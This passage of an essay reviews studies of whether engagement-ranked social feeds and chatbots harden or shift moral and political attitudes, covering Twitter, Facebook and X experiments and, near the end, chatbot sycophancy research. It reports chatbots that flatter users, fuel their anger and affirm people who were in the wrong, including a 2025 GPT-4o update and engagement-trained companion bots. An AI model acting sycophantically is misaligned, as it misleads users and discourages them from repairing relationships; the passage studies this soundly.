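A feed can give people what they say they want without this one-sidedness. In a fourth timeline, Milli and colleagues took half a point off the score of every tweet that expressed hostility to its author's opponents. A hostile tweet that the reader wanted still scored 0.5, above any tweet the reader was indifferent to, so the penalty only broke ties between tweets the reader wanted equally. This timeline satisfied people's stated preferences just as well, halved the share of attacks on the reader's opponents, and avoided the increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

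| Compared with newest-first tweets (in standard deviations) | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with a hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' feelings about their own opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| How much readers wanted the political tweets | −0.18 | +0.79 | +0.81 |
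| **Share of political tweets that attack the reader's opponents** | 34% | 33% | 17% |

The numbers for how much people wanted the tweets in the last two timelines are large because the researchers chose the tweets on that basis. The similarity between the two numbers is more interesting. Participants had only three answers to choose from and often said "yes", so many tweets tied, and the rule for breaking ties was enough to decide whether the feed favoured their own side. The researchers supplied that rule because nobody had asked the participants whether they wanted less hostility towards their opponents. A company that promised to follow stated preferences would have to make similar decisions, and it could use them to show people more or less of the other side.

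There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these timelines. Milli and colleagues hadn't planned this part of the analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory. They could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked for engagement. Even if participants would have welcomed polite tweets from the other side, there may have been very few in that selection, whereas Twitter could search millions of tweets for them. The experiment shows which tweets people turn down from a rather hostile selection, but it is weaker evidence about what they would choose from all the tweets available.

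Companies already mix the two approaches. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that this can improve retention. Engagement still dominates, because people click far more often than they answer surveys. So companies are mostly choosing how much weight to give people's answers. A little more weight might reduce anger, but it might also reduce exposure to opponents unless the company also addresses hostility.

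### Friends of another race or religion

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, found something close to the opposite on Facebook. They started from the observation that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. If a feed learns from snap decisions, it may learn prejudices that its users wouldn't endorse on reflection. They write the probability that someone clicks on a post as

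P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(1 − b·g)))

Here u is how much the user wants to see the post, and g is 1 if its author belongs to another group and 0 otherwise. The bias b is larger when people choose quickly. Suppose a user equally wants to see two posts, one from her own group and one from another, with u = 2 and b = 0.5. She clicks on her own group's post 88 per cent of the time and on the other group's 73 per cent. An algorithm that ranks by clicks puts her own group's post first, even though she has no preference between them.

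The algorithm can also spread one person's prejudice to other people. Because the appeal of a new post is uncertain, the algorithm predicts clicks from how people treated similar posts. If some users avoid posts from a certain group, the predictions for all of that group's posts can fall, including posts it might have shown to users without that prejudice.

In a laboratory test, participants chose among films recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested either the participant's own group or another one. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when the researchers rushed them. A recommendation algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unrushed ones.

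Agan and colleagues then examined two Facebook algorithms, News Feed and "People You May Know", which suggests new friends. They asked users how much they wanted to see various posts by their friends and compared the answers with News Feed's ranking. The feed followed the answers to some extent, but when an American user wanted two posts equally, it tended to rank the one by a friend of another race lower. The gap was large enough that posts from a user's own group in the least wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as posts from the other group in the next quarter up. The researchers found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. They found no detectable bias in "People You May Know". This fits the theory, since people choose friends more slowly than they scroll, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

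The study by Agan and colleagues implies that a feed built from people's answers would show them more posts from friends of another race or religion, although the researchers didn't build one. The stated-preference timeline on Twitter, which was built from such answers, reduced contact with political opponents.

Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side is partly a considered preference, while favouring one's own race may be more of a reflex. This seems plausible, since someone might be ashamed to find that she scrolls past her Muslim friends' posts but happy to say that she doesn't want to hear from the other party. The difference could also arise because people are less honest about race. Agan and colleagues replied to this concern that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination. They also argued that a wish to look good should have affected answers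 about potential friends as much as answers about posts, yet they found no bias there. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't completely rule out dishonesty. The two studies also differ in that the Facebook posts came from people the user had accepted as friends, while many of the tweets came from strangers.

Contact with friends from another group might matter as much for moral stasis as contact with political opponents. A Hindu who regularly sees posts by his Muslim friends may read about experiences that change how he thinks about Muslims, even if nobody argues with him. This exposure is weak, since most of the posts will be about holidays and birthdays, but it is friendly. A feed that learns from users' reflexive reactions reduces it.

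### Posts that conflict with people's values

Political party is a crude measure of someone's moral outlook. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instead used Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, which includes caring, tradition and societal security. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and asked how much each value mattered to them. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts these users followed and from their "For You" feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers could then see which posts from followed accounts the algorithm was more likely to promote into the "For You" feed. Stanford HAI described the algorithm in this study as mistaking outrage for interest.

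Epstein and colleagues compared a person's values with a set of posts by ranking the 19 values for each and calculating how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Compared with users' own values | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | about the same | about the same |
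| What the algorithm promotes | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What they like | – | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| What they repost | – | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| What they reply to | – | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that roughly share their values, and the algorithm then tends to pick the posts that share them less. The negative scores are small, so the feed tilts slightly towards unfamiliar values rather than showing users the opposite morality. For Republicans the tilt is close to zero, and in a replication their score was slightly positive, at 0.04, while Democrats scored −0.20. So the finding that the algorithm promotes posts at odds with users' values holds up for Democrats but probably not for Republicans.

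The algorithm gave the largest boosts to posts expressing conformity to rules, societal security and tradition, with regression coefficients of 0.023, 0.021 and 0.017. Each coefficient measures how much more likely the algorithm was to promote a post if it expressed that value. The algorithm demoted posts about caring, dependability, concern for everyone and the preservation of nature, though by smaller amounts. Whether a feed full of tradition and rules slows moral change depends on the reader. A post that praises tradition reassures someone who loves it but challenges someone who thinks it is overrated, which may be part of why Democrats' scores were lower.

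Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are the cause. People like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to posts to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies were 6.8 per cent of the actions the researchers recorded, but if each counted 27 times as much as any other action, they would make up about two-thirds of the total weight. A Democrat who argues with posts about law and order would then see more of them, argue with those too, and see still more.

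This explanation is appealing, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had 961 labelled actions from 149 people, so 6.8 per cent would be only about 65 replies, and they say the mechanism needs to be tested directly. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the paper in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper, people's likes and reposts clearly fit their values, and even their replies were close to neutral.

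If engagement promotes the wrong values, one response is to let people choose the values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a system that ranks each user's feed by how much weight the user gives each of Schwartz's values. They tested it with groups of 141 and 250 people, and the resulting feeds differed from engagement-ranked ones. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that engagement may favour individualistic values. Epstein and colleagues found only partial support for that on X. Individualistic values got a larger boost overall, but the category of values with the largest boost was a collectivist one that includes tradition and conformity to rules.

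Ranking a feed by chosen values means asking people a broader question than whether they want to see more tweets like this one, and broader questions might bring out broader sympathies. Someone who reacts badly to every post about prisoners might still give a high weight to concern for everyone. But if she chooses the values she already holds, the system will mostly show her posts that express them. Even if she gives openness to change a high weight, she could see little except posts by people who already favour openness. Epstein, who has worked on a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, warns that it is no cure-all and could produce feeds that just echo people's tastes.

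### Does hostile content count?

Engagement ranking shows people more political content that could unsettle their views, at least if all contact with the other side counts. On Twitter it showed participants more tweets from their political opponents, and on X it promoted posts that fitted Democrats' values less well. Ranking by what people said they wanted from individual tweets showed them fewer of their opponents' tweets. But contact with the other side can include insults, which may contain no reason, experience or objection to respond to.

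The published figures allow an estimate of how much of the extra contact was hostile. In the engagement timeline, 46 per cent of political tweets expressed hostility to the author's opponents and 34 per cent attacked the reader's opponents, leaving 12 per cent that attacked the reader's own side. Only 16 per cent of political tweets came from the other side. If the two versions of the paper counted in the same way, about three in four of the other side's tweets were attacks, and someone in Ruth's position would have to read about 25 political tweets to find one from the other side that wasn't hostile.

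However, the researchers defined hostility broadly. They asked whether a tweet expressed "anger, frustration, or hostility" towards a person or group on the other side, and for most tweets they counted any answer above "not at all". A tweet saying that everyone who votes for longer prison sentences is a monster would count as hostile. So would a tweet from a woman who says that her brother shares a cell built for one with two other men, and that she is furious with the politicians who allowed it. But the second tweet describes an experience and makes an objection that could change someone's mind. People who have been treated badly are often angry about it, so a feed that removed all anger would remove many of the objections that matter most.

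Engagement ranking has a real advantage in exposure if tweets like the second one are common. If most of the hostile tweets are like the first, the advantage may disappear, and ranking by stated preference could even do better. The stated-preference timeline showed fewer tweets from opponents mainly because it showed fewer attacks, so it may have included just as many polite ones. We can't tell, because Milli and colleagues don't report how many polite tweets from opponents each timeline contained.

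These researchers also didn't rank any feed by the kind of wish Ruth expressed when she asked for thoughtful posts from the other side. Such a feed might show people more good objections than any of the feeds in these studies. But few people seem to go to a social network for that. When Milli and colleagues asked participants for their main reason for using Twitter, 393 of the 806 chose entertainment, and only 18 chose seeing different points of view.

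## Does engagement ranking hold moral attitudes still or move them?

A feed can show someone more of their opponents without changing their attitudes to those opponents or to anything else. Engagement ranking might freeze people's attitudes by surrounding them with their own side, or move them by rewarding outrage. It might also have little effect, because people get most of their attitudes from elsewhere. The main field experiments have found small changes in some attitudes and no change in others. They didn't test whether people had become less responsive to reasons, so they leave open whether engagement ranking causes moral stasis.

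### How a feed could freeze attitudes

The clearest argument for freezing comes from an economic model by Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024), in *Feed for Good?* Its users want to know some fact, such as how well a Covid-19 vaccine works, and each starts with a private estimate of it. The truth is θ, and user i's estimate is θᵢ, which has an error with variance σ². Two users' errors may be correlated, perhaps because they read the same newspapers. Each user posts a message mᵢ, reads e posts by other people, and then makes a decision, such as whether to get vaccinated. Her enjoyment of the app is

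u = αe − β(θᵢ − mᵢ)² − (1 − β) × average of (mᵢ − mⱼ)²

The first term is the pleasure of reading posts. The second is the discomfort of posting something she doesn't believe, and the third is the discomfort of disagreeing with the people she reads. The higher u is, the more likely she is to keep scrolling after each post. She also wants to learn the truth, because it helps her decide well, but this doesn't affect how long she scrolls.

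In this model, everyone posts an honest estimate. The platform earns money from reading time, so it tries to keep disagreement low. It doesn't read the posts, but it knows how strongly any two users' errors are correlated. If σᵢⱼ is the covariance of their errors, their expected squared disagreement is

E(θᵢ − θⱼ)² = 2σ² − 2σᵢⱼ

The platform therefore fills each user's feed with the people whose errors are most like hers. As it grows, it can find more people whose errors almost match hers. She learns nothing new from their posts, so her estimate stays where it was, with an error variance of σ². In a large chronological feed, which the model treats as a random selection, ten posts would reduce the variance to about a tenth of that.

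The effect depends on the number of users. In an example with four users, one user learns slightly more from the engagement-maximising feed than from one possible chronological feed, because the two people most like her have little in common with each other. A platform with millions of users can avoid such coincidences.

Risco and Lleonart-Anguix also claim that the platform relies too much on similarity, so that users get less diversity than they would enjoy even if they didn't care about learning. They calculate that a user who knows her own estimate expects a squared disagreement with another user of σ² − σᵢⱼ²/σ². This is zero if the other user's errors are identical to hers, but also if they are always the exact opposite. The second result looks mistaken, because if the truth is 5 and Ruth's estimate is 7, someone with the opposite error estimates 3, and they disagree by 4. The formula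 is right only if Ruth's own estimate is exactly true. If we allow for the chance that she is wrong, the people she would most enjoy reading are the same ones the platform picks.

Even with this correction, Ruth still learns less, but for a different reason. She wants to see posts she agrees with while she scrolls, but she also wants to be well informed when she makes decisions. The platform satisfies only the first preference because only that one keeps her scrolling. Her views therefore stay fixed because the feed satisfies one of her preferences at the expense of another. A platform that asked her whether she enjoyed each post might have much the same effect.

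The argument depends on the assumption that disagreement makes people leave. It seems to fail for politics on Twitter, where the algorithm raised opponents' share of political tweets, but it may hold better on Facebook. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), Facebook users who were given chronological feeds saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the normal algorithm must have shown them less of both.

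The model also deals with questions of fact, which have right answers. An anti-realist could reinterpret θ as the view Ruth would hold about prisons if she had heard everyone's relevant experiences. Even then, Ruth is perfectly open-minded and would change her view as soon as an unfamiliar experience reached her. This kind of stasis would be easier to cure than the kind in which people hear an objection and ignore it. As one cure, Risco and Lleonart-Anguix consider putting a post by the user's opposite at the top of her feed. Ruth could then average 7 and 3 and get the right answer. They concede that real users might ignore the post.

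### How a feed could move them

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model what people like and share, and predict movement towards extremes. In their model, each click adds 1 to a post's popularity, and each like or share adds a further amount, η. More popular posts rank higher, where more people click on them. People tend to click on posts from their own side, but they like or share only posts close to their own opinion, and people with extreme opinions do so more readily.

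Suppose 100 people click on a measured post about prison sentences and 5 of them share it, while 60 click on an extreme one and 30 share it. If a share counts as much as a click (η = 1), the measured post leads by 105 to 90. If a share counts twice as much (η = 2), the extreme post leads by 120 to 110, and its higher position then brings it more clicks. Raising η increases a platform's engagement but makes what people read more extreme and, on average, less accurate.

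Facebook made a change of this kind in 2018, when it gave more weight to shares and reactions. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, Germano and colleagues compared people who relied on the internet, and particularly Facebook, for political information with people who didn't. After the change, those who relied on the internet became more likely to report extreme political positions and more hostile to the other side, relative to those who didn't. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, which is hard to guarantee when one group gets its news online and the other doesn't. But because Facebook changed the feed for everyone at once, the comparison can pick up effects that spread between friends.

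### Switching the algorithm off, and on

The largest attempt to test such claims on individual users took place during the 2020 American election. Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers found no significant change in users' positions on political issues, their hostility to the other party or their political knowledge.

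A companion experiment tested the echo-chamber idea more directly by having Facebook show people less from sources that shared their politics. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) gave the result in their title, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. If regularly seeing content from their own side had kept people's attitudes in place, we might have expected some movement when Facebook showed them less of it.

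Both experiments removed something that people had already used for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the reverse, adding an algorithmic feed for people who weren't using one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed, and about a quarter of the 4,965 Americans in the study were using the chronological feed when the study began. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

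People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no detectable difference. This group was three times larger than the other, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the null result.

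Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't. Someone who switches the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led her to, so their posts still appear in her feed.

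This fits the suspicion that engagement ranking moves people and then leaves them stuck, but nobody followed the same people through both stages. The participants who switched the algorithm off had been using it before the study, and they may have differed from those who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge that personality might still matter. If people's views persist because they keep reading the same activists, they may still be able to respond to someone else.

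### Showing people less hostility

Other researchers have left the platform's algorithm running and reordered its results. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. After three days without changes, a browser extension altered participants' feeds for a week.

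In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. The treatment group saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the control group and ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. In a second experiment, with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. Participants saw 23 per cent more hostile posts and became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan feeling.

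These estimates are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and, oddly, a modest increase in hostile posts had as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. The changes also shifted the anger people reported while scrolling by about 5 points out of 100, but had no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects last. They randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that went against stereotypes, such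 as a liberal taking a typically conservative position. A fourth looked for political posts that average Republicans and Democrats would both find valuable, and a fifth added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

On average, the five alternatives reduced partisan hostility by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Individually, only two had a statistically significant effect on hostility: adding news, and favouring constructive posts while demoting toxic ones.

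Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X, likes or reposts. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X. A platform could therefore reduce hostility without necessarily losing engagement, so whatever maximises engagement might not be hostile.

Likes and shares may also teach people to be outraged. Suppose Ruth's calm post about prisons gets two likes and her angry one gets forty. She may write more angry posts and eventually feel the anger she was performing at first. But this depends on angry posts getting more approval than calm ones. Stray and colleagues cite earlier research in which moralising and hostile posts got more engagement, whereas Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Even if angry posts do get more approval, Ruth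 might learn only how to write for an audience. Her angrier posts wouldn't show that her view of prisons had changed, or that she had stopped listening to people who disagree with it.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Hostility to the other party | Other attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
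| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | No significant change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts demoted | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer | – |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder | – |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Down 0.03 standard deviations | No effect on empathy or support for partisan violence |

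### Partisan feeling and moral views

Most of these experiments measured how warmly people feel about the two parties. Ruth could come to like Republicans more without changing any moral view, if she discovers they are friendlier than she thought. She could also decide that prison sentences are too long and still dislike the same people.

The experiments suggest that hostility towards political opponents and other political attitudes can change separately. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested made people less hostile to the other party, but had no detectable effect on their empathy for it or their support for partisan violence. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed people's views on policy and current events but not their hostility, so measuring only hostility would have missed its effect on political attitudes.

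Policy views are closer to moral views but aren't the same. Someone who now ranks inflation above health care may simply have read more about prices. Views on the war in Ukraine probably contain more moral judgement, since they partly concern who is to blame for the invasion. Support for partisan violence is plainly a moral attitude, but most people who already oppose violence have little to revise. None of these outcomes shows whether someone has reconsidered a moral question such as how much a prisoner's suffering matters.

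The shifts also do not show that people were responding to reasons. X's algorithm showed people 58 per cent fewer posts from news outlets and 27 per cent more from political activists. Some participants may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument from an activist, and others because they saw a view often. The feed would have helped moral revision in the first case and caused drift in the second, but the survey answers would look the same.

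### What a null result shows

The null result of Guess and colleagues means that people with chronological feeds ended up with about the same attitudes as everyone else. Because the experiment compared two groups with each other, it doesn't show how much either group's attitudes changed. During an election campaign, both groups might change their minds a great deal, and if they changed by the same amount, the researchers would report no effect.

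The same point makes positive results harder to interpret. Gauthier and colleagues asked about the Trump investigations only at the end of their study, and grand juries indicted Trump twice in August 2023, while the study was under way. The algorithm may have persuaded people that the investigations were unacceptable. Or people on the chronological feed, who saw more posts from news outlets, may have read about the charges and taken them more seriously, while people on the algorithmic feed didn't change their views. In that case the algorithm would have frozen attitudes, and the difference between the groups would be the same. Persuasion is more likely, given the new activist accounts that people followed, but we can't be sure without an earlier measurement.

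An average can also hide movement in opposite directions. If a feed makes half its users more liberal by 0.2 standard deviations and the other half more conservative by the same amount, the average change is zero. Measures of polarisation would detect this if liberals and conservatives were moving apart, but not if some people in each camp were becoming more moderate while others became more extreme.

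The 2020 experiments were also short. Vaisey and Kiley found that most American adults' survey answers stay close to a settled baseline over four years, so we shouldn't expect much change in three months whatever the feed does. The experiments could detect a difference in partisan hostility of about 0.03 standard deviations. American partisan hostility rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over forty years, or just under 0.03 a year, so the experiments could have missed a feed effect as large as an average year's increase.

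Experiments on individuals may also miss effects that spread between people. If Ruth switches to a chronological feed, her friends still read the engagement-ranked one and tell her about it, and the people she follows still write for its algorithm. Germano and colleagues suggest this as one reason why Facebook's 2018 change, which affected everyone, seems to have had effects that the later experiments didn't find. In their data, the shift towards extreme positions also seems to have taken time to appear.

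Even a perfect null result would have two possible explanations. Ruth's view of prisons might stay the same because her feed never mentions them, in which case she may be entirely open to argument. Or it might stay the same because she has read a hundred good posts on the subject and dismissed every one.

### How to detect stasis

To tell these apart, researchers would have to give people a reason and see what happens. Suppose they randomly assign people to an engagement-ranked feed or a chronological one for six months. They then show half of each group a prisoner's account of sharing a cell built for one with two other men, and ask everyone how much prison conditions matter, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of the feed on responsiveness is

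D = (E₁ − E₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

E₁ and E₀ are the average answers of people on the engagement-ranked feed who did and didn't read the account, and C₁ and C₀ are the same averages for the chronological feed. If the account raises answers by 4 points in the engagement group and 10 points in the chronological group, D is 4 − 10 = −6, and the engagement-ranked feed has made people less responsive to it. The two groups might have given identical answers before anyone read the account, in which case an ordinary experiment comparing only those answers would have produced a null result.

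This would be expensive. D compares two differences, so detecting a D of a given size takes about four times as many people as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups. Researchers would also need to ask several questions on several occasions, since people often answer the same moral question differently within days. They should ask again after a few weeks, because a moving story can affect people for only an afternoon.

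The researchers would need to test bad arguments as well as good ones. People whom a feed has made gullible might respond just as strongly to an insult about prisoners as to the prisoner's account. The researchers could conclude that people respond to reasons only if the account moved them more than the insult did. Using accounts that challenge both liberals and conservatives would also help the researchers avoid mistaking movement towards their own politics for open-mindedness.

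Finding people to compare is harder, because most participants have spent years on engagement-ranked feeds, and six months away may not undo the effects. The users in Gauthier and colleagues' study who had already chosen chronological feeds are a better comparison group, but they may once have used the algorithmic feed, and people who choose a chronological one may be unusually open-minded to begin with.

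The experiment would also miss the kind of freezing that Risco and Lleonart-Anguix describe. Their users would respond to the prisoner's account if they saw it, but their ordinary feeds would never show it to them. To detect this, researchers would have to count how often people's feeds contain a reason or experience that goes against their views. Some of the data already exists, because the browser extension that Stray and colleagues used recorded 196 million items from participants' feeds, but someone would still have to decide which items contained such a reason or experience.

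## Do chatbots that users approve of harden their moral judgements?

Engagement optimisation and preference satisfaction are harder to separate in chatbots than in social media feeds. Researchers can compare a feed built from the posts people tap with one built from the posts they say they want. But if a chatbot tells Ruth that she was right to shout at her sister, she may both rate the answer highly and come back the next evening, so the same answer scores well on stated preference and on engagement. In experiments, people affirmed by a chatbot end up surer that they are right than people contradicted by one. Compared with a neutral chatbot, an affirming one has mostly had no detectable effect on moral judgements.

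### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and within days it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The company scores a model's answers with several reward signals during training, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. So users' ratings were probably only part of the cause.

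Before the release, the company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the users had responded well.

| Signal | How the company used it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Training and testing | Stated preference about one answer |
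| Choices between two answers side by side | Testing | Stated preference between answers |
| Usage patterns | Testing | Engagement, and retention if they include return visits |
| Expert testers' doubts | Testing, but overruled | Neither, since testers judge how the model ought to behave |

OpenAI doesn't report results for ratings and usage separately, so we can't tell how much engagement influenced the release. But the new training signal was based on users' feedback on answers, not on how long they spent using the chatbot.

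In the two days after the release, user feedback also helped the company see its mistake. Ruth, for example, might give a thumbs-up to each answer that takes her side and still complain when she notices that the chatbot takes everyone's side.

### Training on conversation length

Other companies have trained chatbots directly on engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this for an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The language model was tiny by today's standards, but the experiment is still useful because it compared several signals on real users.

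The researchers labelled the chatbot's replies in millions of partial conversations. Under one scheme, a reply counted as good if the user sent at least a certain number of further messages, and under another, if the user didn't press a button to ask for a different reply. They then trained a small second model to predict these labels. For each user message, the chatbot drafted several replies, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. The researchers gave different versions of the chatbot to separate groups of new users and followed each group for thirty days.

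| Replies the app favoured | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ones likely to keep the conversation going | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Ones the user was unlikely to reject | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Ones likely to do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The percentages compare each version with the same chatbot without the second model. Avoiding replies that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention about twice as much as aiming for longer conversations did. Asking for a different reply is behaviour, but it also shows fairly plainly that the user didn't want the first one. So a company that cares only about whether users come back still has a reason to find out what they approve of.

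In moral advice, too, an answer that users approve of can shorten the conversation. Suppose a chatbot tells Ruth to ring her sister tonight and apologise, and she closes the app and does it. She might give that answer a thumbs-up, but a system that learns from conversation length would count it as a failure because she stopped writing. It would do better by asking what else her sister has done to annoy her. Irvine and colleagues didn't look for this effect, and didn't measure whether longer conversations contained more agreement or changed anyone's views.

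Users' star ratings were a weaker guide to conversation length. About 84 per cent of ratings on the app were the maximum four stars. When Irvine and colleagues trained the second model to favour replies likely to get four stars, conversations grew by only 1.2 per cent, within the margin of error. Favouring replies likely to get at least three stars added 9.8 per cent. Avoiding replies that people disliked seems to have lengthened conversations more than finding ones they loved.

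### Hearing that you were in the right

The clearest evidence that affirmation affects moral judgements comes from experiments about quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, eleven leading models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of these cases. The forum's judgements could be mistaken, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they may reflect the norms of one population. Newer models may also behave differently.

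Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how this affects users. In two of them, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to affirm the user's actions or not to, and the affirming version did so about as often as commercial systems. Afterwards, everyone rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much affirmation changed these ratings compared with criticism.

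| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone of the reply nor the label significantly changed these effects. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read affirmation.

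The published percentages imply that, after discussing a real conflict, people rated themselves at about 5.2 if the chatbot had affirmed them and 4.2 if it hadn't. This difference could arise because affirmation hardened their judgements or because criticism softened them. We don't know how they would have rated themselves without either conversation. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

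We also don't know who had behaved badly in the real conflicts. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts in which people might change their minds. Some participants may have had little to apologise for, and if so, the critical chatbot's responses to them were wrong.

Even so, the experiments suggest one way affirmation could slow moral revision. People seem to respond to a chatbot's objections, and a sycophantic chatbot raises fewer of them. It was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Ruth might well listen to her sister's side of the story if a chatbot raised it, but a sycophantic one would be less likely to do so.

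Participants also rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than the critical ones. In the live chats and one of the imagined conflicts, those who received affirming replies gave 13 per cent higher ratings for how likely they were to return. Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy drives engagement. That is plausible, but both results are stated preferences, and participants only predicted whether they would return.

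### Political views and one-sided facts

Ruth could become surer that she was right about one quarrel without changing any general moral attitude. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied political attitudes, which are closer to general moral ones, in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty, talked to one of four chatbots, and then gave both ratings again. One chatbot validated their views, one challenged them, one had no special instructions, and one talked about cats and dogs as a control. Later experiments used newer models and added the topics of abortion, immigration and universal health care.

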